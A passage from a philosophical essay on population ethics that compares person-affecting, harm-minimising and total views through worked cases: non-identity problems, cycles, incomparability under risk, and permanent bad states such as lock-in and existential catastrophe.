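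Adding Good and Mediocre to the choice breaks the condition. The happy people in Good and Mediocre each exist in only one future, so none of them could have been better off. Total harm is 0 in Mediocre and 100 in both Good and Empty, whereas the total view ranks Good first. The two views still agree about the order of the bottom three futures, Empty, Miserable and Worse Miserable.

A drawback of this agreement is that a person-affecting theorist must also accept, as on the total view, that it doesn't matter how misery is spread. If existing people fare the same, a future with 100,000 new lives at −1 is worse than one with 1,000 new lives at −90, because the new lives contain 100,000 points of harm rather than 90,000. Many people would disagree, because a life at −1 is only just worse than neutral. Pummer thinks that different people's points of view add up only partially. Someone who agrees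 could hold that no number of complaints about a life at −1 can outweigh 1,000 complaints about a life at −90.

We could give extra weight to severe harms and still have a ranking. If we square each person's harm before adding, the 1,000 lives at −90 count for 8.1 million and the 100,000 lives at −1 count for only 100,000. But 8.2 million lives at −1 would still be worse than the 1,000 lives at −90.

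It is harder to hold that no number would be enough. Surely 10,000 lives at −89 are worse than 1,000 at −90, and 100,000 lives at −88 are worse again. If each step multiplies the population by ten and makes each life one point better, 89 steps take us from the original 1,000 lives to a vast population at −1. If every step makes things worse and "worse than" is transitive, this final population is worse than the original one. Larry Temkin is willing to question transitivity. In *Rethinking Rethinking the Good* he stresses how much we have to give up to keep it, and warns against choosing too soon between plausible views that conflict. But without transitivity, the comparisons may not give us a ranking.

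### A cycle among good lives

Minimising harm no longer matches the total view if a happy person could exist in more than one future, at different levels of wellbeing. Pummer discusses a choice of this kind, which Parfit put to Temkin in the 1980s.

| Option | Amy | Bobby | Carley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | doesn't exist |
| B | doesn't exist | 100 | 50 |
| C | 50 | doesn't exist | 100 |

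If we chose C, Amy could complain that she would have been 50 points better off in A, so on Pummer's view we have a strong requiring reason to choose A over C. If A and C were the only options, nobody could complain as strongly about A, because Carley wouldn't exist in it. By the same reasoning, B beats A because of Bobby's interests and C beats B because of Carley's, so every option loses to another one.

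On Pummer's rule, an option is wrong if it loses to even one alternative. All three options would therefore be wrong, although everyone in them has a good life. The total view avoids this result because it counts the three as equally good, since each contains 150 points of welfare.

The cycle is also a problem for someone who compares the options two at a time. Suppose A, B and C are plans, and each change of plan makes an existing person one point worse off. Starting from A, we would switch to B, then to C and then back to A, leaving that person three points worse off for nothing.

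If we put a minus sign in front of every number in the table, the cycle disappears. Between the new A and C, for instance, Amy is 50 points worse off in A, and A also creates Bobby at −50, while C creates Carley at −100. Each option contains 100 points of harm, so the two are tied, and the other two pairs are tied in the same way. In the original case, nothing made up for Amy's loss in C, because Carley's 100 points of happiness gave us no requiring reason to create her.

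Pummer describes three responses to the cycle and doesn't choose between them. One is to deny that the reasons form a cycle when all three options are available, and say that there is an equally strong requiring reason against each. Total harm gives this result if we measure it against all the options together. In A, Bobby has 50 fewer points than he could have had, and the same is true of Carley in B and Amy in C. The total harm is therefore equal in all three, and we may choose any of them.

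We could instead accept the cycle but hold that permitting reasons make every option permissible. Pummer attributes roughly this solution to Podgorski and Thomas. This solution is hard to combine with Pummer's own permitting reasons, which depend on differences in happiness. If the welfare in the table is all happiness, A, B and C contain the same amount of it.

The remaining response is to change the tournament rule. When every option loses to some alternative, we may choose one that loses by the least. Here all the defeats are equally large, so we may again choose any of the three.

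The problem with these responses is easier to see if we raise Amy's level in C from 50 to 90. In a choice between just A and C, C contains 10 points of harm and A contains none, so a view that minimises harm favours A. If B is also available, A and B each contain 50 points of harm and C still contains 10, so the view favours C. We wouldn't choose B, but its availability reverses the order of A and C. The rule about losing by the least also favours C when B is available. Both rules pick an option in every choice, but neither gives a single ranking that holds across choices.

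### Happy lives that could have been happier

Measuring harm against all the available options raises a further problem, which Thornley takes from Meacham. Suppose we can create nobody, create Amy at welfare 99 and Bobby at 100, or create Amy at 100 and Bobby at 99. If we create them, whoever is at 99 is harmed, because they could have been at 100. If we create nobody, nobody is harmed. So if we have to minimise total harm, we must not create Amy and Bobby, even though both would have wonderful lives and neither could complain about existing.

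Thornley points out that anyone in the early stages of a twin pregnancy is in much the same position. The parents will have to divide their time, money and attention, and each twin could do slightly better if the parents favoured that twin. Even an equal division harms both in this sense. A view that forbids people to have twins for this reason is mistaken.

The same reasoning applies to whole futures. Suppose Good comes in two versions, with the same 1,000 new people in each. In one, half of them are at 81 and the others are at 80, and in the other the two halves change places. If the existing people are at 50 whatever we choose, each version of Good contains 500 points of harm and Empty contains none, so we would have to choose Empty. Any real society could have treated some of its members better at the expense of others, so this reasoning would count against nearly every future with people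 in it. Unlike Holtug's argument for antinatalism, which requires at least one miserable life, it applies even if nobody's life is miserable.

Comparing options in pairs avoids this result. If the only alternative to creating the twins is creating nobody, neither twin could have been better off. Between the two ways of creating them, one twin's gain of a point balances the other's loss. No option loses to another, so we may create the twins or not. But pairwise comparisons also produced the cycle of Amy, Bobby and Carley. Comparing all the options together avoids that cycle but brings back the problem of the twins, so neither method lets a view that minimises harm avoid both problems.

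We can also defend having the twins by appealing to Pummer's permitting reasons, since a complaint about one missing point is weak compared with gratitude for 99. But as we saw, those reasons don't settle how to handle the cycle.

### Adding an option to the non-identity problem

Thornley builds these difficulties into an argument against every person-affecting view. In the latest version, which he calls a dilemma over trilemmas, narrow views face one trilemma and wide views face another. If none of the ways out is acceptable, we must sometimes create people just because they would be happy.

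The argument starts from an ordinary non-identity case, in which we must create either Amy at welfare level 1 or Bobby at welfare level 100. On a narrow view, we may do either. Thornley's Expanded Non-Identity case adds the option of creating both with mediocre lives.

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | doesn't exist |
| Bobby alone | doesn't exist | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

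A defender of a narrow view might say that we may still create Amy alone. But creating both would be better for Amy, would add only a person with a good life, and would make the two equally well off, so leaving Amy at 1 seems hard to justify. The defender might answer that creating both would harm Bobby, who could have had 90 more points. Thornley replies that this is a reason to create Bobby alone, at 100, but not a reason to choose an option in which Bobby doesn't exist, since he would have a good life if we created both.

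Suppose instead that we may create both. We would then be allowed to reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to add Amy with a mediocre life. Even total utilitarianism forbids this, because the total would fall from 100 to 20. Person-affecting views were supposed to protect people from losing out so that others can exist. Having the option of not creating someone doesn't excuse giving them a much worse life than we could have, so it wouldn't help the defender to say that Bobby's existence was up to us because we could have created Amy alone.

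If both of these options are wrong, we must create Bobby alone. Creating Amy alone was permissible before, but adding an option that we must not choose has then made it wrong. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie when the choice was apple or blueberry. When the waiter told him there was also cherry, Morgenbesser switched to blueberry.

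Changing the numbers doesn't help much. If Amy and Bobby would be at 2 in the option with both, it is easier to accept creating Amy alone but harder to accept creating both. At 20 each, the reverse is true. Thornley suggests adjusting the numbers until the two seem equally implausible.

The best option for a narrow view is probably to accept that we must create Bobby alone. Minimising harm gives this answer, since the harm is 9 if we create Amy alone, 90 if we create both and 0 if we create Bobby alone. Pummer's tournament rule gives it too, if nobody would suffer. Under that rule, creating Amy alone loses to creating both, which loses to creating Bobby alone.

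A new option can also make an old one wrong. In *Acts and Outcomes*, Parfit (1996) considers a choice about whether to bear a great cost to save one of a stranger's arms. Doing so would be heroic, and refusing would be permissible. But if we could save both arms at the same cost, it would be wrong to save only one, though still permissible to save neither.

This only partly answers Thornley, because saving both arms is permissible, whereas creating both Amy and Bobby isn't. The availability of a wrong option doesn't normally make another option wrong. If we could save the stranger's other arm only by killing a bystander, saving one arm would still be heroic, and the stranger couldn't complain that we had failed to save both. So perhaps we could tell Amy that we kept her at 1 because giving her 10 would have meant wronging Bobby.

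Amy has a good answer to this. Killing the bystander is wrong whatever else we could do, but creating both Amy and Bobby is wrong only because we could have created Bobby at 100. If we create Amy alone, we still haven't created Bobby at 100 or protected him from anything, so we can't use his complaint to excuse what we did to her.

Thornley objects that the defender still can't say for whose sake we must create Bobby. It isn't better for Amy, who won't exist. If it were for Bobby's sake, we would have had to create him in the original choice too. The defender can reply that we must create Bobby because every other option leaves someone with an unanswered complaint. Amy would have one if we created her alone, and Bobby would have one if we created both. Nobody has a complaint if we create Bobby alone. But then Amy's complaint about having too little leads to her not existing, which Joe Horton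 calls the problem of backfiring complaints. A defender who treats complaints as limits on what we may do can accept this more easily than one who thinks complaints tell us what to do for people.

### Making the choice in two steps

On a wide view, we must create Bobby rather than Amy even in the original choice, so adding the option of creating both doesn't make a permissible choice wrong. Thornley tests wide views with his case Two-Shot Non-Identity. We first decide whether to create Amy at 1 or nobody. Once that decision is locked in, we decide whether to create Bobby at 100 or nobody. Person-affecting views allow either choice at each step, considered separately. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, the result is the same as if we had created Amy rather than Bobby in a single choice.

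Thornley derives a contradiction using a case with two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby from being created. If someone ties the levers together, we can only pull both or neither, so we have to choose between Amy and Bobby.

1. On a wide view, it is wrong to pull both levers when they are tied together.
2. If tying the levers makes no moral difference, it is also wrong to pull both when we can move them separately. So if we have already pulled the left lever, it is wrong to pull the right one.
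3. If our past choices make no moral difference, it is wrong to pull the right lever whether or not we have pulled the left one.
4. Pulling the right lever is just declining to create Bobby, so we must create him. Person-affecting views deny this.

A defender of a wide view must therefore say that it matters whether someone has tied the levers together, or that it matters what we did in the past.

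Thornley calls a view permissive if it always lets us pull the levers one after the other. Permissive views have an awkward consequence in the most familiar non-identity case, in which someone can have a worse-off child now or a better-off child later. Parents can usually have both children or neither, so the case is more like the separate levers than the tied ones. A permissive wide view therefore implies that a woman does nothing wrong if she has the worse-off child now and later decides against having another, even though wide views were supposed to explain why she should have waited.

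Olle Risberg suggests that tying the levers matters because it removes the options of creating both people and creating neither, and that perhaps we may create only Amy when those options are available. Thornley replies with a machine with four buttons, for Amy alone, Bobby alone, both and neither. On Risberg's proposal, we may press the button for Amy alone, although we could have pressed the one for Bobby alone. Few people attracted to a wide view would accept this. In Pummer's Basic Non-Identity case, it also seemed wrong to create Amy, even though we could have created nobody.

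On restrictive wide views, we may never create Amy and then decline to create Bobby. These views make the ethics of having a child depend on facts about family history that seem irrelevant. If a friend asked whether she may stop at one child, we would need to know whether a second child would be happier than the first. If so, she would have to have the second, even if the first was born decades ago. And if she had once declined to have a child who would have been happier than the one she is considering now, she would be wrong to have this one, however wonderful its life would be.

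The best defence uses resolute choice, a theory on which we adopt a permissible long-term plan and then stick to it, even if some of its steps would have been optional without the plan. Creating nobody, creating Bobby alone and creating both would all be permissible plans, but creating Amy alone would not. If we have created Amy as part of a plan to create both, we should then create Bobby. Past choices matter here because they are parts of a plan, and people often think that starting something can commit them to finishing it.

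Thornley thinks resolute choice is inappropriate in this case, though he doesn't reject it in general. By the time we decide whether to create Bobby, Amy exists and our decision won't affect her. Bobby's life would be just as good whether or not we had created Amy, so if we must create him for his own sake, we would have to create him even if we had never created Amy. If we must create him for nobody's sake, the requirement isn't person-affecting.

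A defender could avoid this by saying that the first choice is the wrong one. Someone who creates Amy while planning never to create Bobby chooses a bad plan then, but has no duty to Bobby later. This also explains why we wouldn't blame a couple who had Amy because they believed they could have no other child, and then learned that they could have had Bobby. Thornley considers views like this, which depend on what people foresee or intend, and doubts that intentions affect whether an act is permissible. The intention not to have another child also seems innocent in itself. But the defender can reply that we should judge the whole plan, which includes having Amy. It is still uncomfortable that two people could create the same child in the same circumstances, and one of them act wrongly only because of what they plan to do years later.

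The problem hardly affects the choice between Good and Mediocre. We can bring about only one of the two futures, so our choice resembles the version of Thornley's case in which the levers are tied together. A wide view can therefore require us to choose Good, though Thornley's case casts doubt on whether the view correctly explains why we should.

Thornley's cases also lose their force if the lives are miserable. Suppose Amy would be at −1 and Bobby at −100. If we can decide about them separately, we should create neither, and whether we created Amy doesn't affect what we should do about Bobby. If we have to create exactly one of them, we should create Amy. We reach both answers by adding up the same two amounts of misery, so the order of the steps doesn't matter.

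### Permissions without a ranking

Defenders of person-affecting views might reply that they never claimed to rank outcomes. Pummer's theory is purely deontic, and to decide what to do, we only need to know which of the available options are permissible. The cycle of Amy, Bobby and Carley would be a serious problem for a theory of value, because no outcome can be better than itself. It is less serious for a theory of permissions, as long as at least one option is permissible.

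This is a reasonable reply to the cycle, but it doesn't answer Thornley's objections, which are already about what is permitted. He argues that on narrow views, the presence of a forbidden option can change which other options are forbidden, and that on wide views, the arrangement of two levers can do the same. Someone who gives up ranking outcomes still has to explain these changes.

Doing without a ranking is also a disadvantage when we don't know which options we will have. Suppose the present generation wants to leave instructions for people who will choose among futures that nobody has thought of yet. If the order of two futures depends on what else is available, the instructions can't just list futures from best to worst. They can do so for futures in which everyone we might add would be at or below zero, because the order by total harm never depends on the other options. A defender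 of permissions can therefore rank these futures even while leaving good ones unranked.

### An argument against incomparability

Another way to avoid a ranking is to say that some outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Bader holds this about any two populations of different sizes, and Mogensen's reply to Holtug relied on it for cases where happy people are added. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, argue that such views conflict with two attractive principles about risk. A revised version, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, centres on the same two principles.

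Suppose that two possible people would have good lives if they existed, and that nothing we do affects anyone else. We can choose between two lotteries that depend on the same toss of a fair coin.

| Lottery | Person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of Two | First person | 80 | doesn't exist |
| One of Two | Second person | doesn't exist | 80 |
| Both or Neither | First person | 81 | doesn't exist |
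| Both or Neither | Second person | 80 | doesn't exist |

Each person has a 50% chance of existing in either lottery. Their individual prospects differ only in that the first person would be at 81 instead of 80 in Both or Neither. Under the principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good, one lottery is better than another if everyone has the same chance of existing in both, some people have clearly better prospects in the first, and everyone else's prospects are just as good. So Both or Neither is better.

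A principle called Negative Dominance leads to the opposite conclusion. It holds that one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. One of Two always produces one new person, while Both or Neither produces two or none. If adding a person always makes outcomes incomparable, and one extra point isn't enough to change this, then no possible outcome of Both or Neither is better than any possible outcome of One of Two. By Negative Dominance, Both or Neither therefore isn't better.

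The assumption about the extra point is hard to give up. If any improvement to one outcome made it better than the other, the original outcomes would seem to have been equally good rather than incomparable. So a defender of incomparability has to reject either Personal Good or Negative Dominance.

On Bader's view, the same conflict arises for miserable lives. We can replace 80 with −50 and 81 with −49, and the populations will still be different sizes. His refusal to rank Empty and Miserable therefore leads to this conflict, besides being hard to believe. Minimising harm avoids the conflict for miserable lives because it treats each additional miserable life as making an outcome worse.

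Tarsney and colleagues report that Bader, who noticed the puzzle independently, would give up Personal Good. The principle depends on how good lotteries are for people, and one might object that nobody benefits from how their life might have gone. An egalitarian could also reject it because it ignores inequality in the actual outcome. But Personal Good ought to appeal to someone with a person-affecting view, because it compares only what the same people can expect and doesn't require any claim about whether existing is better than not existing.

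A lottery described by Tarsney and colleagues is independent evidence that the two principles can't both be true without exception. It has infinitely many possible states, each two-thirds as likely as the one before. In the first state, one person exists, at −1. In the second, that person is at 1 and two others are at −1. In the third, those three are at 1 and four more are at −1, and so on. Miserable people always outnumber happy people by one, so total welfare is certain to be −1. Yet each person, if they exist, is twice as likely to be happy as miserable.

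If all the signs are reversed, total welfare is certain to be 1, but everyone is twice as likely to be miserable as to be happy. Personal Good then implies that the original lottery, which is certain to produce more misery than happiness, is better. If total welfare determines which outcomes are better, Negative Dominance rules this out. Both principles are open to doubt in infinite cases, so it is less surprising that we might have to give one up in finite cases too.

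Tarsney and colleagues think it is most natural for defenders of incomparability to give up Negative Dominance, and they suggest replacing it with a weaker principle. If adding one of our two people would make things at least as good, Both or Neither has a better outcome when the coin lands heads, because it adds two people and one of them is at 81. If adding one of them would make things worse, it has a better outcome when the coin lands tails, because it adds nobody. Either way, one of its outcomes is better than an outcome of One of Two, so we can call Both or Neither better without knowing which supposition is true.

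This reply suits people who think incomparability means there is no fact about which of several complete rankings is correct. Someone who thinks it is simply true that adding a happy person is neither better nor worse can't use it, because they think both suppositions are false. They can say instead that the value of an outcome only summarises how it affects each person, and that the summary leaves out something that matters when we compare lotteries. Both or Neither gives the first person a better prospect and the second person an equally good one, which someone whose basic concern is for individuals could take as a sufficient reason to prefer it. But they would then have to accept that one lottery can be better than another even though none of its possible outcomes is better than any of the other's.

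## Permanent states without hope of improvement

Each of our five futures adds only one generation of new people. Real futures last longer, and one generation's choices can affect how all later generations live. If things go badly, later generations may be able to fix them, or they may inherit a state they can't change.

A permanent state is a condition of a civilisation that none of its members can end or substantially improve. A hopeless state is a permanent state in which people live miserable lives. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) describes a case called Secret Lock-in, in which a dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people expect it to win within their lifetimes. Only the dictatorship's inner core knows that its technology has made the regime impossible to overthrow. If life under this regime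 falls below the neutral level, the state is hopeless even though most people expect it to end, because "hopeless" describes their actual prospects.

Greaves points out that the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity, so a permanent state lasts only as long as the civilisation does, not for an infinite time. A collapse that takes five centuries to repair isn't permanent, and neither is a thousand-year tyranny that a revolt could have ended at any time. Extinction lasts forever, but it isn't a hopeless state, because nobody is left to be miserable.

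Someone might be able to end a state but be very unlikely to do so. In another of Greaves's cases, a global dictatorship will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term "lock-in" for entering a state, or a path towards a state, that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. By this definition, an immortal ruler who could free everyone tomorrow but almost certainly never will has locked in the regime, even though it isn't strictly permanent.

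A society can also stay in a bad state without a ruler. An entry on dystopias on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, repeats Scott Alexander's example of a society in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but each obeys because the others would kill them if they didn't, so they could end it only by acting together.

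### Lost potential

Writers on catastrophic risk usually say that permanent states are bad because of what humanity loses. Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, which Greaves quotes, covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) distinguishes a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord imagines a totalitarian regime that enslaves everyone, and a catastrophe that leaves people as foragers forever in a ruined environment. *The Precipice* excludes new dark ages, however terrible, because they wouldn't permanently destroy humanity's potential.

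Potential is hard to define exactly. If it is the value of the best future still possible, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow hasn't reduced it much, since a wonderful future remains possible. Another suggestion is to define it as how well we could expect things to go if humanity acted as well as it could, but this ignores the cases that worry people, in which humanity doesn't act well. Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the value that humanity would lose by going extinct immediately and painlessly.

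We can apply this definition to our example. Suppose each future generation would have 1,000 people at 80, and some event permanently changes their welfare level to w. If we add up welfare, the fraction of value lost is

L = (80 − w) / 80.

Extinction loses 100%, permanent mediocrity at 5 loses 93.75%, and permanent misery at −5 loses 106.25%. Greaves suggests that a "large fraction" might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. Permanent mediocrity is an existential catastrophe by either standard. It is almost as bad as extinction, and permanent misery at −5 is only slightly worse than extinction.

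Someone with a person-affecting view can't explain in this way why these states are bad. Most of the loss is happy lives that nobody gets to live, and on a narrow view those missing lives give nobody a complaint. The fall from 80 to 5 then matters much less than the fall from 5 to −5, although it is more than seven times as large. Greaves acknowledges that it is less clear what person-affecting views imply about extinction. People who don't think extinction would be enormously bad need another standard for measuring catastrophes, and Greaves leaves open what it should be. For a person-affecting view, the natural standard is how serious the complaints of the people in the state would be. Ord's phrase "little or no value" is too coarse, because a dystopia of little value might contain many miserable people or none.

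### Smaller lasting losses

Bostrom also proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that a lasting loss can matter enormously without being drastic. In its main example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian control and loss of diversity would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

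The paper divides the effect of an action x, compared with a baseline b, into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The change in expected value is

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first part comes from changing the risk of catastrophe, and the second from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. Let V be the value of the future without the world government, and suppose there are no other risks. Forming the government then adds 0.01V by preventing extinction but subtracts 0.05V by making the future worse. Maxipok recommends forming the government despite this net loss of 0.04V.

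Maxipok would be a good guide if almost all likely futures were either nearly worthless or close to some very high value. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that we shouldn't expect this. A permanent dictator could make the world anything from wonderful to horrific, and might know what is good without caring about it. Groups with different values might divide resources so that only some places flourish. The paper therefore recommends paying attention to any event if the decisions surrounding it could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. In our example, a policy would reach this threshold by permanently lowering the level of future people from 80 to 79.92.

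The argument is harder to apply on a narrow view. Suppose first that existing people would bear the costs of the world government too. Each of them would avoid a 1% risk of losing the rest of their life, but would certainly lose 5% of its value. They would be better off without the government, so a narrow view supports the same conclusion as *Beyond Existential Risk*.

Suppose that the controls tighten only after everyone alive today has died, and that the people who live under them have a welfare level of 76, whereas different people would otherwise have lived at 80. The total view still implies that we should not form the government. But on a narrow view we should form it, because existing people gain from a lower risk of being killed and nobody can complain about being at 76. The case for preventing small permanent losses in good futures therefore relies on comparing the welfare of different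 people, which narrow views do not allow.

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. The paper considers it at least fairly plausible that a hell with ten times as many victims would be ten times as bad. A person-affecting view that adds up complaints also implies this, and it implies that modest improvements would matter. If each life in a lasting hell were at −47.5 instead of −50, the complaints would be 5% smaller in every generation, even if different people were making them.

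### What permanence adds

Permanence can make a bad state worse because each new generation adds victims, but a short catastrophe can have just as many. In one of Greaves's cases, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in this century, all with lives of unmitigated torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. Greaves suggests that we might still want to require permanence in a definition of existential catastrophe, because in the realistic cases welfare stays low for the rest of history. But on a view that adds up complaints, a hundred generations of 1,000 people at −5 are exactly as bad as one generation of 100,000 people at −5.

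Permanence also removes the chance of correction. Ord tells Fitch that humanity usually learns by trial and error, but that after an existential catastrophe "we won't have a next time." To see how much this can matter, suppose that people are at −5, but each generation has a 10% chance of ending the state for its successors, after which nobody is miserable. Over a hundred generations, the expected number of miserable ones is

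1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹⁹ ≈ 10,

so we should expect about 50,000 points of complaint. If someone removes the chance of escape at the start, there will be 500,000. The extra 450,000 points are the misery that escape would have prevented, so we would be counting the same thing twice if we added a separate penalty for losing the chance.

If people in the state have a welfare level of 5, losing the chance of escape is much less bad on a narrow view. People who would have been alive during the reform might have been better off, and their losses count. But the reform would also have changed who was born afterwards, so on this view the people with mediocre lives who are born instead lose nothing.

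Finally, knowing that nothing will improve may make people worse off. In Secret Lock-in, Greaves is inclined to regard the discovery of the truth as evidence that a catastrophe has happened, rather than a catastrophe itself. That seems right, but the discovery can still hurt people. If despair lowers everyone from −5 to −8, each generation's complaints rise from 5,000 points to 8,000. This effect depends on what people believe, so people who wrongly think their state is permanent will also despair, and those who never discover the secret won't.

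Despair can give people complaints in a state that would otherwise have been mediocre. If it lowers everyone's welfare from 5 to −1, they are miserable and have a complaint, but if it lowers their welfare only to 1, there is no objection to creating them on a narrow view. By contrast, telling existing people that their state will never improve makes those same people worse off than they could have been, so their despair counts whatever their welfare level.

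| View | More people in the state | No chance of correction | Despair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Doesn't count people who aren't alive yet | Counts if people alive now would have benefited | Counts for people alive now |
| Comparing only how the same people fare | Doesn't count people who exist in only one future | Counts for people who would exist either way | Counts for people who would exist either way |
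| Minimising total harm | Counts new people if they are miserable | Also counts if correction would have prevented misery | Also counts in miserable lives |
| Wide views | Count mediocre lives too, if others could have had better ones | Also count correction that would have led to better lives for different people | Count at any level |

Presentism handles permanent states especially badly. A presentist starts to count the victims once they are born, but by then it is too late to do much for them, because only people who lived before them could have prevented their misery.

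### A hundred generations

To see how these views treat duration, suppose that every generation has 1,000 new people, that none of them exists in more than one possible future, and that existing people have a welfare level of 50 whatever happens. The new people could all be at 80, but a permanent state might instead leave them all at 5 or all at −5.

| Generations | Welfare lost at 5 instead of 80 | Complaints at 5 on a narrow view | Complaints at −5 |
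|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 750,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 7,500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 75,000,000 | 0 | 5,000,000 |

On the total view, the loss per generation is 75,000 points for mediocrity at 5 and 85,000 for misery at −5. On a narrow view, the people at 5 never have a complaint, however long the state lasts, whereas complaints at −5 grow by 5,000 points with each generation.

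A mistake about the neutral level also matters more the longer the state lasts. If lives we scored at 10 are really neutral, a thousand generations of seemingly mediocre lives at 5 contain five million points of complaint. Anyone who relies on a narrow view to excuse a lasting state of poor lives therefore needs to be confident that those lives are really above the neutral level.

A miserable state might also end. Let Recovery be a future with ten generations at −5 followed by ninety at 80, and let Permanent Misery be one with a hundred generations at −5. The table leaves out the existing people, who fare equally well in all three futures.

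| Future | Total welfare of new people | Complaints about misery |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 7,150,000 | 50,000 |
| Permanent Misery | −500,000 | 500,000 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 |

On any view that counts all miserable lives, Recovery is better than Permanent Misery. On a view that compares only how the same people fare, neither future is better, because none of the new people exists in both. If the two futures had the same people until the misery ended, anyone alive then would be better off in Recovery, so Recovery would be better on this view too. But the difference between the later generations, who suffer most of the misery in Permanent Misery, would still not count.

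The views differ more on whether to choose Recovery or Empty. The total view favours Recovery, while minimising total harm favours Empty, because the happiness of the last ninety generations doesn't remove the complaints of the first ten. On Pummer's view, later happiness is a permitting reason, so choosing Recovery might be permissible even though the people who suffer don't share in that happiness. Thomas's formula permits either choice, because the new people's average welfare is 71.5.

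None of these calculations depends on the order of the generations. Ninety happy generations followed by ten miserable ones would have the same total welfare and the same complaints as the reverse order. Many people would prefer the future that ends well, and the early sufferers might be comforted to know that their descendants will be happy. On these views, that comfort matters only if it makes the sufferers' lives better.

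Suppose we don't know whether the misery will end. There is a probability p of Recovery, and otherwise Permanent Misery will follow. The total view prefers this gamble to Empty if

7,150,000p − 500,000(1 − p) > 0,

that is, if p is greater than about 6.5%. Above this probability, Thomas's formula permits us to take the gamble. Minimising expected harm always favours Empty, since even Recovery contains 50,000 points of complaint. If p is only 1%, as in Greaves's case of the dictatorship, the expected complaints are 495,500 points instead of 500,000. For a view that counts only complaints, so small a chance of escape makes very little difference.

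### People who are already trapped

The discussion so far has covered people who would not have existed without the choice that led to the state. For people already alive when the state begins, we can compare their lives in it with better lives they could have had, or with dying earlier, so almost every person-affecting view can count what happens to them.

Suppose our 100 existing people have accumulated 25 points each when a dictatorship takes over. Each would otherwise have finished life with 50. Under the dictatorship, the rest of each life is worth −5, so each finishes with 20. Each person therefore loses 30 points, for a total loss of 3,000. Presentists, necessitarians and defenders of wide views can all object to the takeover on their behalf.

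Mogensen reports that, on the most widely accepted account, death harms someone to the extent that their life would have gone better if they hadn't died then. On this account, dying at the takeover wouldn't harm these people, because it would leave each of them at 25, which is 5 points better than living under the regime. Their remaining lives aren't worth continuing, though their lives as a whole are well above the neutral level.

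The answer depends on what we think would have happened otherwise. Mogensen discusses McMahan's example of a young woman who steps off the kerb and is killed by a bus. If the bus would otherwise have hit her without killing her immediately, she might have had only a few weeks left with terrible injuries, so she might seem to lose very little by dying. If the bus would otherwise have missed her, she loses most of her life. Likewise, an existing person's death in the takeover seems a benefit of 5 points if we assume that the regime would have ruled anyway, but a loss of 25 if we compare it with the life they would have had in freedom. A regime can't excuse killing people on the grounds that it would otherwise have made their lives miserable.

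Hope can change whether living on is better for them. Let h be the probability of an early liberation that would still allow each person to finish at 50. Living on has a higher expected value than dying if

50h + 20(1 − h) > 25,

that is, if h is greater than one in six. The liberation has to come within their lifetimes, so a regime that falls the day after the last of them dies is just as bad for them as one that lasts for ever, unless their own welfare depends on what happens to their descendants. Existing people therefore give nearly every view a reason to resist the takeover, but their own interests don't explain why it would be worse for the regime to last a thousand years than a hundred.

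People born into the state also count as existing people once they are alive. They can't escape or substantially improve the state, but someone may be able to make it slightly more bearable. Raising 1,000 people from −5 to −3 benefits each of them, and raising people in a mediocre state from 5 to 6 benefits them too. On a narrow view, we have reasons to help in both cases, even though there was nothing wrong with creating the people at 5.

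### Whether permanent mediocrity refutes narrow views

*Future generations* (Parfit, 1982) raises the non-identity problem for long-term policies, and permanence makes the problem more vivid. Suppose the 100 existing people can gain 1 point each by adopting a policy that keeps all later generations at 5 instead of creating different people at 80. On the total view, after a thousand generations the policy has produced a loss of 75 million points and a gain of 100. A narrow view permits the policy, and if we have to minimise total harm, we must adopt it.

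A defender of the narrow view can reply that the state's duration adds nothing to the objection. If 1,000 people at welfare level 5 have no complaint about being created, neither do a million. Anyone who thinks the first generation has no complaint should say the same about the thousandth, and anyone who thinks it does have one can reject the narrow view without considering later generations. The reply is fair, but when the state is permanent, the existing people can't say that their successors will have a chance to improve things.

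The people in the example have lives that are good overall, but the defender may also suspect that we tend to picture them as frustrated, oppressed or in pain because their civilisation can never improve. If their lives do contain suffering, Pummer's view can give us a reason against the policy, and that reason grows stronger the longer the state lasts. We saw that if everyone has only 0.05 points of suffering in either future, his account of silencing gives us a reason worth at most 50 points to create 1,000 people at 80, which is less than the existing people's gain of 100. But that gain comes only once, while each generation adds a new reason. If silencing removes half the reason against creating the happier people, each generation adds 25 points, so five generations add 125, which is more than the existing people's gain.

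This assumes that the reasons simply add up. If they add up only partially, as Pummer thinks, he might still be able to condemn a long period of mediocrity while permitting a single generation of it.

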